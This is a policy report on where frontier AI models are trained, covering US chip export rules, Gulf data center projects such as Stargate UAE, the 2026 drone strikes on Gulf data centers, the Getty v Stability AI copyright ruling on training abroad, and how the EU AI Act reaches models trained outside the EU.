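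The exemption for recommender systems is harder to police. Engineers can switch the same chips from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, and the customer may not let the operator see what it runs. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba need chips for both. BIS could ask for records of how the chips were used, but it would mostly rely on the customer to describe its work truthfully.

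BIS has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties that include restrictions on their exports to the United States and new licence requirements for chips. This gives host governments a reason to act even where their own laws don't require it, and the five named countries have already faced a licence requirement. But a government that can't see who rents the chips may fail to stop evasion that it doesn't tolerate, and BIS would then have to decide whether to penalise the country anyway.

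These efforts target companies from China and other embargoed countries. BIS justifies them on the grounds that advanced models could help a rival with weapons, espionage, cyberattacks or disinformation. An American developer that moved its training to Malaysia to avoid a safety law at home would be exempt from both licence requirements, and BIS's main record of the move would be reports from the developer's supplier.

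## American developers and the data centers of the Gulf

American export rules now let American developers train their largest models in most other countries. The most ambitious projects that would enable this are in the Persian Gulf, where President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. No American developer appears to have trained a frontier model in either country yet.

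### The campus in Abu Dhabi

On May 15, 2025, the American and Emirati presidents unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such campus outside the United States. Two days earlier, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security had dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, including its cap of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips for the UAE.

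G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that will cost about $30 billion. Stargate is a joint venture in which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank build data centers. G42 will build the Emirati cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, according to the Emirati president's website (*Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE*, 2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* adds that G42 will probably own the chips. OpenAI would then be using Emirati-owned chips on Emirati soil, which would give the UAE more control than if Oracle owned them.

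On November 18, 2026, Epoch AI still listed the site's operating power as zero. Three weeks later, Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts were complete. Epoch AI expects these buildings to hold chips equivalent to 253,000 H100s, about five times the old country cap. It expects the cluster to reach one gigawatt around January 2028.

Chip licenses could slow this down. Reported export agreements suggest that G42, Oracle or both can buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, needed a little over 200 megawatts to run about that many chips in late 2025. A year's allowance would therefore fill the two finished buildings, and filling the whole gigawatt would take about five years. Newer chips tend to use more power each, so it might take less time.

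In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American data centers. The two governments also promised stricter checks on customers and reserved the campus's computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers. None of these conditions covers how developers test their models.

Official descriptions of the campus emphasize inference. The Commerce Department promises "latency-friendly" services for the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 km, and the Emirati president's website also mentions fast inference. But the same hardware can also train models. Running at 40% of their top speed, chips equivalent to 253,000 H100s would take about two months to perform as much computation as was used to train Grok 4. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene on Nvidia's GB200 systems, and Stargate UAE will use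 the next version, the GB300.

### Saudi Arabia's projects

Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, belongs to the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund. It plans to build more than 6 gigawatts of capacity and wants to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, according to an Arabic report in the Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah on Gulf data centers and the risks of war (2026).

Much less is under construction. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the two companies have started building the first 100 megawatts of a 1.5-gigawatt campus on the Red Sea coast. DataVolt, a Saudi data center company, hopes to export computing power, and *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) describes its efforts to shorten construction times.

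In October 2026, Humain expanded a deal with Nvidia by 84 megawatts, including 50 for an American customer that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) doesn't name. If Humain fits as much computing power into each megawatt as Epoch AI expects in Abu Dhabi, that customer could take under seven weeks to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in the revoked American executive order. The customer may only want to run finished models, but outsiders can't tell.

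### Power, permits and money

*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models the finances of the same 100-megawatt AI data center in ten countries to study how companies choose between them. In the model, the time needed to get the site running mattered more than electricity prices, taxes or construction costs.

In the model, such a data center in the United States is worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay lowers that value by about $550 million, because the owner earns nothing from the chips in the meantime. Doubling the price of electricity lowers it by only $441 million. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the cost of building a data center and cost about the same everywhere, so cheap land and labor don't save much.

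A typical project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the UAE, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. The UAE is fast partly because officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI first. A developer in the United States may have to deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments.

But the UAE's advantage over the United States is small, and the war with Iran that began in February 2026 may have removed it. The table compares the data center's value in the UAE with its value in the United States.

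| Scenario | Value compared with the United States |
|---|---|
| No war | 3.5% higher |
| Short war: six-month delay, some extra construction and insurance costs | 1.7% lower |
| Long war: one-year delay, higher extra costs | 7.8% lower |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because companies keep much of the relevant data private. They also note that 100 megawatts is no longer enough for frontier training. A developer that needs a gigawatt on one site might value the UAE's control over its utilities more than the model suggests.

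Gulf money also attracts American developers. G42 is paying for Stargate UAE's buildings, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE*. OpenAI gets a data center without raising all the capital itself, and Emirati money also goes into its American sites. Brookings notes that several frontier developers depend on private capital, which gives Gulf investors a way into AI infrastructure.

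### Delays and opposition in the United States

Connecting a new data center to the grid can take up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the traditional center of the American industry. Even a company with a place in the queue may have to wait more than two years for a large transformer.

Many developers avoid the queue for grid connections by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) counts seven Stargate sites in the United States, with over 9 gigawatts of planned capacity, and at least three will use on-site gas plants. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that on-site power can save a year or more, but it costs more than grid power. Turbines are also getting harder to buy, and one big manufacturer has sold out through 2028.

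Local opposition is growing too. Lordstown, Ohio, where Stargate has a site, has banned future data centers, and residents have fought the Stargate project in Michigan. Legislators in Virginia, Georgia and Oklahoma have proposed bills to block new data centers. On November 3, 2026, voters sided against data centers in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states.

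A company that loses a local vote can usually try another county or state. Phillips-Robins and colleagues attribute America's speed to this kind of "jurisdictional arbitrage", though here the companies are seeking permission to build. A developer that moves a project from Ohio to Texas remains under the same federal law and avoids President Trump's threatened tax on building abroad.

These obstacles haven't stopped OpenAI from expanding at home. In January 2025, it committed to securing 10 gigawatts of American capacity by 2029. By April 2026 it had secured more than that, including over 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026). However, only one of the seven Stargate sites, Abilene, was in operation at the time.

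### Where the largest sites are

Epoch AI tracks 99 large AI data centers around the world, with room for 15.7 gigawatts of computing equipment. The five largest are all in the United States and account for 28% of that capacity. The table compares them with Stargate UAE.

| Site | Owner | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceX | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 MW |
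| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 MW |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | probably G42 | 0 MW in November 2026; 200 MW in the first two buildings |

The database may still cover the United States better than other countries. All 13 sites were American when Epoch AI launched it in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). But a foreign site as big as Colossus 2 would be hard to overlook, because its cooling equipment would be visible from space.

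Epoch AI argues that few countries could host the whole industry. It expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. It estimates that 30 gigawatts is about 5% of American power generation and 2.5% of China's, but 25% of Japan's, 50% of France's and 90% of Britain's.

Electricity supply is also a problem in the Gulf. Running 30 gigawatts for a year would take about 263 terawatt-hours, or a third of the electricity that the six Gulf states generated in 2023. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) reports that the Abu Dhabi campus alone could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

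This is a good argument against the whole industry moving abroad, but a weaker one against a single developer moving its training. A frontier training run needs one large site or a few linked ones, and Epoch AI accepts that smaller countries could host a few gigawatt-scale data centers. A developer could keep its inference in the United States and train in Abu Dhabi. If the UAE finishes its first gigawatt on time, it will have enough power for such a run.

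### The strikes of March 2026

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf. Amazon said in a statement carried by Fortune (2026) that drones "directly struck" two in the UAE, and another landed near the third, in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off power. Fire suppression systems then caused water damage.

Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Drone activity disrupted its services in Bahrain again later that month, and Amazon asked customers to keep moving their work to other regions. Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* cites Reuters as saying that the strike in the UAE was the first known military disruption of a major American technology company's data center. Amazon's cloud services in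 the region still hadn't fully recovered in September.

Customers who only run finished models can switch to another region fairly quickly. A developer in the middle of a training run would have a harder time. It could resume from a saved copy of the model, but it would need another available cluster of the same size.

In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. Six people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus. The Straits Times reports that the first phase will probably continue with added protection, while the rest of the 5 gigawatts will probably go to several sites around the country, some underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

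Spreading the campus out would make it harder to destroy but harder to use for one huge training run. Sites within the UAE would be close enough that developers could still train one model across them, but only with enough fiber between the sites.

### Theft, foreign law and dependency

Brookings lists physical attack as one of four risks of frontier data centers abroad, and notes that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a building's safety. Air defenses and reinforced walls are expensive and may not stop a long campaign of cheap drone attacks.

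Theft is another risk. A thief might take chips, software or the trained model, and a spy with secret access might tamper with a model during training. Researchers told Transformer in late 2024 that China would find it easier to steal models trained abroad, partly because American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate there. Theft matters for safety as well as competition, because whoever stole a model could run it without the developer's safeguards, and regulators might not know the copy existed.

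Host governments could use their legal powers to make AI safer or to misuse it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect countries that host training to have a substantial say over which safety evaluations a model must pass. A developer that left the United States to avoid safety tests could face new ones from the government of the country where its chips are located. That government could also make more harmful demands, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that Gulf governments want to use AI for surveillance and social control.

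Dependency is the slowest of the four to appear. Once a company has spent tens of billions of dollars on a site, it can't easily leave, and the host country can use this in a diplomatic dispute. Brookings compares the situation, with some reservations, to the world's reliance on Taiwan for advanced chips. The UAE has far less influence than that, since its first 200 megawatts equal about 1% of the capacity in Epoch AI's database.

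### The case for building in the Gulf

According to Brookings, none of these risks makes foreign hosting unacceptable in itself. It suggests deciding which kinds of work can go to which countries. Running a chatbot for Emirati customers exposes much less than training an unreleased model, although the finished model's parameters still have to be at the data center.

The Gulf can add capacity when American grids can't, and it pays part of the cost. It also has its own customers. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says that the UAE will be the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

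There is also a diplomatic argument for selling chips to the Gulf, which is that governments there might otherwise move closer to China. Huawei's shortage of chips weakens this threat for now, but the UAE gave up AI ties with China to get American hardware. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress told Transformer that conditional sales could support a "chips-for-peace" system, in which countries accept shared rules on AI in return for chips. The present conditions wouldn't achieve this by themselves, because they restrict who may use the chips but place few limits on what anyone may build with them.

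Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend continuing to work with the Gulf but spreading more of the data center construction among democratic allies such as Canada, Australia and the Nordic countries. This is partly for safety, because they think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, which would raise the risk of a serious AI accident.

### Whether any developer went abroad for lighter safety rules

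OpenAI has given its reasons for choosing sites in two statements, neither of which mentions lighter safety rules. Its 2025 announcement of Stargate UAE mentions helping allies get access to AI, reaching up to half the world's population from one place and attracting Emirati investment to the United States. Its 2026 statement on more American sites lists power, land, permits, transmission lines, workers, community support and the readiness of its partners.

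None of the other announcements, news stories and policy papers cited above quotes a developer giving that reason either. The sample is small, and much of it concerns OpenAI and the Gulf, so another company may have said something different elsewhere.

The regulations that these documents blame for pushing companies abroad are rules about building data centers. Transformer's examples are regulators who rejected Amazon's plan to take power from a nuclear plant, and a rare species of bee that reportedly led Meta to give up a site. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, mentions nondemocratic countries with "regulatory flexibility" just after discussing permits and energy. Out of context, the phrase could easily look like evidence that companies are escaping AI safety law.

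A developer that did want lighter safety rules would have good reasons not to say so. Admitting it would annoy regulators at home and give lawmakers an argument for extending their laws to training abroad. The developer could also truthfully cite electricity as a reason for training abroad, since a country with spare power may also have light AI rules. Even its executives might not know which advantage had mattered more.

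Public data can't fill this gap. Satellite images show how big a data center is and roughly how much power it can use, but Epoch AI says that outsiders often don't know who is using the chips. Humain's unnamed customer is one example. Outsiders would also need to know whether the user was training a model and why it had chosen that site.

American developers have also had few federal safety duties to avoid by going abroad since the 2023 executive order was revoked. Their behavior so far is therefore weak evidence of what they would do under a strict law. Internal documents would be better evidence, as would a developer moving its training abroad soon after a new safety law passed, despite having plenty of electricity at home.

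Copyright law may already affect where companies train. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that it could make frontier training difficult in some countries, because developers train models on huge amounts of other people's writing and images. A developer worried about this would have a reason to train elsewhere even if it didn't object to safety tests.

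## Getty Images v Stability AI: a claim that turned on where training took place

In November 2025 the English High Court ruled in a case against a developer that had trained its model abroad and then offered it at home. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI, the English company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, for copyright and trade mark infringement. Getty lost most of the case. It had already dropped its main claim, about copying during training, because it had no evidence that any training took place in the United Kingdom.

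### What Getty alleged

Stable Diffusion makes pictures from written descriptions. Its developers trained it on huge numbers of captioned pictures from the internet. Getty sued in January 2023, alleging that Stability had copied millions of its photographs without permission. Stability accepted that the training had used at least some pictures from Getty's websites.

Getty's main claims each required it to show that a certain event happened in Britain, and the event differed between claims. The table lists the event for each claim, based on the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025).

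| Claim | What had to happen in Britain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copying during training | Stability copied Getty's pictures while training the model | Getty dropped the claim for lack of evidence |
| Copying in the output | The model produced images that copied Getty's | Getty dropped the claim after Stability blocked the prompts in question |
| Secondary infringement | Stability imported or dealt in an "infringing copy" | Getty lost and got permission to appeal |
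| Trade marks | Stability's model gave users images with Getty's marks on them | Getty won a small part |

### Where the training took place

Stability used a computing cluster in Amazon's cloud, outside the United Kingdom. Stability said in its defence that the cluster was in the United States, according to LegalTechTalk's *Stability files defence in important test case on AI and UK copyright*. The first version of the model came out of research at German universities, and two of the researchers used the cluster over the internet. The list of training pictures came from LAION, a non-profit organization in Hamburg. Britain's main connection to the training was Stability, which supplied the computing power.

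Getty at first inferred from where Stability's employees worked that the training took place in Britain, as the law firm Freshfields explains in *High Court refuses Stability AI’s application for summary judgment*. The inference was plausible because engineers often try out a model on a laptop or desktop before the main training run, and an engineer who downloaded Getty's pictures to a laptop in London would have copied them in Britain.

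Stability asked the court to throw the claim out in 2023. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, said he was confident that no UK-based employee had ever worked on developing or training the model. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the judge, Joanna Smith, said the evidence would on its face strongly support Stability if this were the trial. But she thought Mostaque's evidence might be "inaccurate, or incomplete", as The Fashion Law reported, and she let the claim go ahead.

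Getty dropped its training claim in June 2025, after the witnesses had testified and shortly before closing arguments. By then the case had lasted nearly two and a half years.

The judge therefore made no finding about where the training took place. In a second ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (High Court of Justice, 2025), she dismissed the training claim but wanted the order to record that Getty had abandoned it, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided it. The case leaves open whether training a model in Britain on unlicensed pictures breaks British copyright law.

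### Why the place mattered so much

Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where someone copies a work normally applies to the copying, as the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. By Stability's account, the training process downloaded each picture to Amazon's storage and then made temporary copies in the chips' memory. All of this happened on the cluster, so British law didn't cover the copying, even though the company was English and British users could download the trained model.

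This part of copyright law depends on where the copying happens, not on the developer's nationality. In AI training, copying happens wherever the chips and storage are. A developer can therefore change which country's copyright law applies by renting a data center abroad, without moving its headquarters or giving up any customers.

The copyright owner also has to prove where the copying took place, but the developer has most of the records. The law firm Sidley reads the case as a reminder that owners must show that the acts of copying occurred in the UK, "not just that they happened".

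Stability didn't escape copyright law altogether. If the cluster was in the United States, American law covers the copying, and Getty is suing Stability there too. Getty plans to use the English court's findings of fact in the American case, according to Travers Smith's *A limited win for the AI industry*. American developers usually rely on the defence of "fair use", which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Over 70 copyright cases about AI have reportedly been filed in American courts, but it's still unclear how far the defence covers training.

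Other countries have different rules. Singapore lets developers who have lawful access to works copy them to train models, even commercially. The EU has a similar exception, but copyright owners can opt their works out.

### Whether a model can be an "infringing copy"

Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an article made abroad and imported into Britain is an infringing copy if "its making in the United Kingdom would have constituted an infringement". A business that imports or sells such an article is liable if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the article is an infringing copy. For example, a British shop could be liable for importing and selling unauthorized copies of a novel printed in another country.

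Getty argued that the same rule covered Stable Diffusion. If Stability had trained the model in Britain, it would have copied Getty's pictures unlawfully. Getty said this made the model an infringing copy when it reached Britain, although Getty accepted that the model contained none of the pictures.

The judge rejected Stability's argument that an "article" had to be a physical object. People can now store and sell copies without any physical object changing hands, and she thought Parliament could not have meant to leave authors unprotected when they do. So a file can be an article, and downloading it onto a computer in Britain counts as importing it.

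The judge rejected Getty's claim because Stable Diffusion's parameters had never contained Getty's pictures. She held that an infringing copy must be a copy, meaning that it must contain the work at some point. She relied partly on *Sony v Ball*, a 2004 case in which a memory chip that held Sony's data for a fraction of a second was an infringing copy, but only while it held the data.

The file sizes support her view of the facts. The full LAION dataset takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the early versions of Stable Diffusion fit into a 3.44-gigabyte file. That file has little more than one byte, enough to store one letter, for each of the roughly 3 billion pictures in the subsets that the developers used.

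Getty pointed out that the statutory test depends on how the article was made. The judge answered that "making" a model means producing the final file, not the training that led up to it. Taylor Wessing (2026) summarizes her view as a distinction between dealing in a copy and using a process that may involve infringement but produces something other than a copy.

Getty's barrister, Lindsay Lane, warned that developers could carry out infringing acts abroad and then import "the fruits of those acts". The judge thought Parliament could not have intended the law to cover a model that wasn't itself a copy. That may be the right reading of a 1988 statute, but it means that, as Lane warned, a developer can do something abroad that might be illegal in Britain and lawfully import the product, as long as the product doesn't contain the works.

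Models do sometimes contain works from their training data. The expert witnesses agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to ones it was trained on, because a model can memorize a picture that is repeated many times during training. Getty didn't claim that this had happened to any of its own pictures. An owner who could prove that a model had memorized their work would have a much better case. The UK government cites a Munich court's ruling against OpenAI, in which the judges treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorized them.

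### The appeal, and what it can't change

The judge gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025, calling it a question on which "the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects of Gen AI*, Getty's main complaint is that the judge gave too little weight to the explicit wording of the statute. The case reached the Court of Appeal in 2026, as Pinsent Masons noted in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, and the High Court's reading stands unless the Court of Appeal overturns it.

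A win for Getty could be expensive for Stability, because the judge also set out what she would have found if the model had been an infringing copy. People in Britain had downloaded later versions of the model perhaps millions of times. Stability had distributed those versions itself and had reason to know that the training data included copyrighted pictures taken without consent.

Even then, the import rule would apply only to models that people bring into the country. Stability also runs DreamStudio, a website where users type a prompt and receive a picture. Getty accepted that using the site involved no import, because the model stays on servers outside Britain and the user never gets a copy. The judge said such a remote service could never amount to secondary infringement, whatever the statute meant by "infringing copy".

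This matters because many developers offer their best models only as a remote service. If Getty wins its appeal, a developer that copies its model to a data center in London would probably be importing it. The developer could avoid this by serving British users from abroad, and few people generating images would notice the extra delay.

### The trade mark claim

Getty succeeded only on trade marks, where the place of training did not matter. Getty and its subsidiary iStock print their names across preview pictures, and some versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced these watermarks in distorted form. Trade mark law covers the use of a name in the British market, so Getty could rely on the images that users in Britain received.

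Getty's win was narrow. The law firm CMS describes the infringement as isolated, historic cases involving iStock watermarks and, for one version of the model, Getty's own. The judge rejected the claim that the watermarks had damaged Getty's reputation. She also refused Stability permission to appeal. The IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim* explains that Stability would therefore have to ask the Court of Appeal directly. Stability has since retired the models.

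### Stability's reasons for training abroad

The case doesn't show that Stability chose a foreign cluster to avoid British law. Stability said it used the cluster to offer computing power to academic and non-profit researchers and to promote open-source AI. Nobody had to prove or disprove this, because Getty had dropped the claim to which it might have been relevant.

Stability's staff expected trouble over copyright. In a June 2022 chat, two months before the first release, people including Mostaque discussed removing watermarks from the dataset and a possible "PR/legal fight". In the passages the judge quotes, they worried about the data but didn't mention where to put the computers.

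The dispute also didn't involve safety oversight, since Getty didn't allege that Stability had skipped a safety test or hidden a dangerous ability. Its main claim failed because copyright law requires the copying to have happened in a particular country. But a law requiring safety tests before a model is sold in Britain would apply wherever the model was trained.

### British policy on models trained abroad

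The UK government consulted on AI and copyright from December 2024 to February 2025 and received 11,520 responses. Large AI companies told it that they train their foundation models (general models that others can adapt) outside the UK, usually in the United States. They did not say that copyright was the reason.

The government itself expects flexible copyright law to attract training, alongside computing power, energy costs and other regulation. These influences are hard to separate because the United States has both fair use and most of the largest AI data centers. Still, this is a clearer official acknowledgment that law can affect where models are trained than anything in the announcements about Gulf data centers.

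Copyright owners and developers both accept that training abroad avoids British copyright law, but they want opposite remedies. Some owners want Britain to apply its law to models trained overseas. Many also want developers to disclose their training data, because owners can't enforce their rights without knowing who used their work. Getty also called for disclosure after the judgment.

Developers argue that strict British rules raise their costs and push training abroad without protecting anyone. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, told the government that developers will train on British data anyway and that Britain will simply lose the "economic upside".

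The developers are probably right that strict rules for training in Britain do little to stop training in America, but that doesn't mean looser rules would bring the training to Britain. The government doubts they would, because companies already established abroad may see little reason to move.

The owners' proposal would address foreign training more directly, but developers might respond by withholding their models from British users. The government seems to take this risk seriously, since it says any new enforcement measures must preserve the country's access to the latest technology.

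At first the government preferred to let developers copy works for training unless the owner had opted out. Only 3% of respondents supported this, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred this option. It also decided not to change copyright law for AI systems developed outside the UK for now, partly because the Getty appeal was still pending, according to LexBlog.

For now, British copyright law affects small companies more than large ones. Many British start-ups take a foreign model and train it further on specialist data, such as medical records or legal texts. The government thinks they are less able than large companies to do this abroad, because they lack the money and legal staff to work out another country's rules.

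## The EU AI Act and other rules that do not depend on where training took place

Getty had to drop its main claim because it couldn't show that Stability had copied its pictures in Britain. Developers can't avoid the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, by training elsewhere. Its duties begin when a developer offers a model in the EU, so a model trained in Texas or Abu Dhabi falls under the same rules as one trained in Paris.

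### How the Act reaches a foreign developer

Under *Article 2*, the EU AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, even if the provider is based outside the EU. A provider is whoever develops a model, or has somebody else develop it, and offers it under their own name, for money or for free. A general-purpose model can do a wide range of tasks, like the models behind chatbots. "Placing on the market" means making the model available in the EU for the first time.

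None of these definitions mentions where a model is trained or where its servers are. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on such models, a developer can place a model on the market through a download, an app, a cloud service or an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model). This is wider than the British import rule in the Getty case, which doesn't cover a model that stays on foreign servers. A company in Texas that sells subscriptions in France has placed its model on the EU market, even if no copy of the model is in Europe.

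Article 2 also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that somebody uses in the EU. A system is a finished tool, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications, and a model is the part inside it that generates the output. The Act has separate rules for systems and models, and the output provision mentions only systems, which matters when a developer never releases its model. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, but Article 2 keeps all of these provisions.

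### Duties that grow with training compute

The Commission sorts models mainly by the computation used to train them. The last column gives an example of each size from the earlier comparison of training runs.

| Training compute | Usual status | Main duties | Model of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^23 FLOP | Not general-purpose | None of the duties for general-purpose models | Pluralis-8B |
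| 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose, if it generates language, images or video | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of the training data | Covenant-72B |
| Above 10^25 FLOP | General-purpose with "systemic risk" | All of the above, plus safety testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | Grok 4 |

The Act presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold is as capable as the most advanced models and could do serious harm across the EU. The developer can argue that its model is weaker than the figure suggests, and the Commission accepts or rejects the argument. The Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the top category if the model's abilities justify it.

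A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that the model will reach it. Frontier runs pass this threshold quickly. The chips planned for the first two buildings of Stargate UAE, running at 40% of their top speed, would reach it in about 28 hours, and in two weeks they would do twelve times as much computation. A developer planning such a run knows in advance that it will pass the threshold, so the Commission could learn of a run in Abu Dhabi before it starts. But the duty applies to models the developer intends to offer in the EU, so a developer that hasn't decided where to sell has an excuse to wait.

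Safety testing includes deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. The cybersecurity duty covers both the model and its "physical infrastructure", so European law can require better protection against theft at a data center in the Gulf.

A foreign developer must also appoint an authorized representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there, which gives the regulator someone within its territory to deal with. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

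A foreign developer can't easily pass its duties to a small European partner by letting the partner modify the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of Grok 4, the threshold is about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP.

### What the Commission can do, and since when

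The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission promised a cooperative first year, especially for developers that signed its Code of Practice, a voluntary set of measures for complying with the Act. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Other parts of the Act have a different timetable, and DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* describes August 2, 2026 as only the "original" date for most of them.

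The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand the technical documentation, which must describe the training process, data, compute and energy used. As adopted in 2024, the Act also lets the Commission evaluate a model itself and order the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million, no matter how little of that turnover came from Europe.

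The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Developers are most likely to want one on copyright and internal use.

### Recital 106 and copying abroad

Every provider of a general-purpose model needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by respecting copyright owners' opt-outs from training.

Article 53, which creates this duty, doesn't mention copying in other countries, but *Recital 106* does. Recitals are numbered paragraphs that explain the purpose of the Act's articles. Under Recital 106, the duty applies "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which the copying for training took place. The stated reason is that no provider should gain a competitive advantage in the EU by following lower copyright standards elsewhere.

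Suppose a developer trains a model in Singapore on articles from a German newspaper that has opted out. Singapore's exception for training may make the copying legal there. But if recital 106 applies as written, a developer that offers the model in the EU should have left those articles out. It would have to decide this before training, because removing the articles from a finished model is difficult and training a new model is expensive.

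The developer could object that the rule appears only in a recital. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) explains that recitals help courts interpret the articles but don't bind anyone by themselves. Article 53 doesn't mention any effect abroad. The Commission could reply that "policy" in Article 53 is vague and that the recital shows what lawmakers meant by it. This is a normal use of a recital, but the argument becomes harder to defend if the court decides that the recital adds a duty of its own.

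Another objection concerns territory. Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, contrasts copyright law, which is territorial, with the AI Act, which regulates any model available in the EU. MLex's *EU's copyright, AI rules create extraterritorial gap, think tank report warns* (2025) summarizes the brief as a warning that the two clash. The duty is also somewhat circular. EU copyright law doesn't cover copying in Singapore, so a policy to comply with that law would seem to require nothing of a developer that copies there. The recital makes sense only if it extends European opt-outs to places where European copyright law doesn't apply.

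In the recital's defence, the EU is setting a condition for selling in Europe, which the developer can refuse by staying away. It isn't declaring the copying in Singapore illegal. Bristows' *Training AI models and extraterritorial application of copyright rules* finds the demand for a policy "uncontroversial" on its face and locates the difficulty in the recital's reference to training elsewhere. The defence seems good enough to let the Commission fine a developer that has no policy at all. It would help the newspaper less in an infringement suit, because the newspaper would still have to find a country whose copyright law the developer had broken.

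The newspaper would at least start with better evidence than Getty did. The duty to publish a summary of the training data doesn't depend on recital 106, which Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* explicitly links to the copyright policy. The summary describes the data regardless of where the developer copied it, so a copyright owner may learn from the summary that a foreign company used their work.

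### One model, in and out of the EU

Suppose an American developer trains a model in Abu Dhabi with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It sells the model in the EU for a year, then sells it only outside the EU, and finally restricts it to its own staff.

| Stage | Duties that clearly apply | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| On sale in the EU | All those for a model with systemic risk | Whether the copyright policy must cover copying abroad |
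| On sale only outside the EU | No new ones from the developer's own sales | Duties left from the earlier sales, sales through other companies, and output that reaches the EU |
| Used only by the developer | None beyond dispute | Whether the Act covers internal use |

A developer has to do more than close its European accounts to withdraw from the EU. The Act defines when a model first reaches the market but is less clear about when the developer's duties end, and the Commission expects documentation to stay up to date "throughout the model's lifecycle".

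Other companies may also bring the model into the EU. If an American firm builds it into accounting software and sells that software in Germany, the model's original developer stays responsible for it unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A careful developer would therefore write the exclusion into its contracts, and responsibility for the model would most likely pass to the software firm.

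The Act's rules for systems could also apply to the chatbot if its output is used in the EU, for example when an American agency uses it to write product descriptions for a German shop. This provision does not impose the testing and reporting duties for models.

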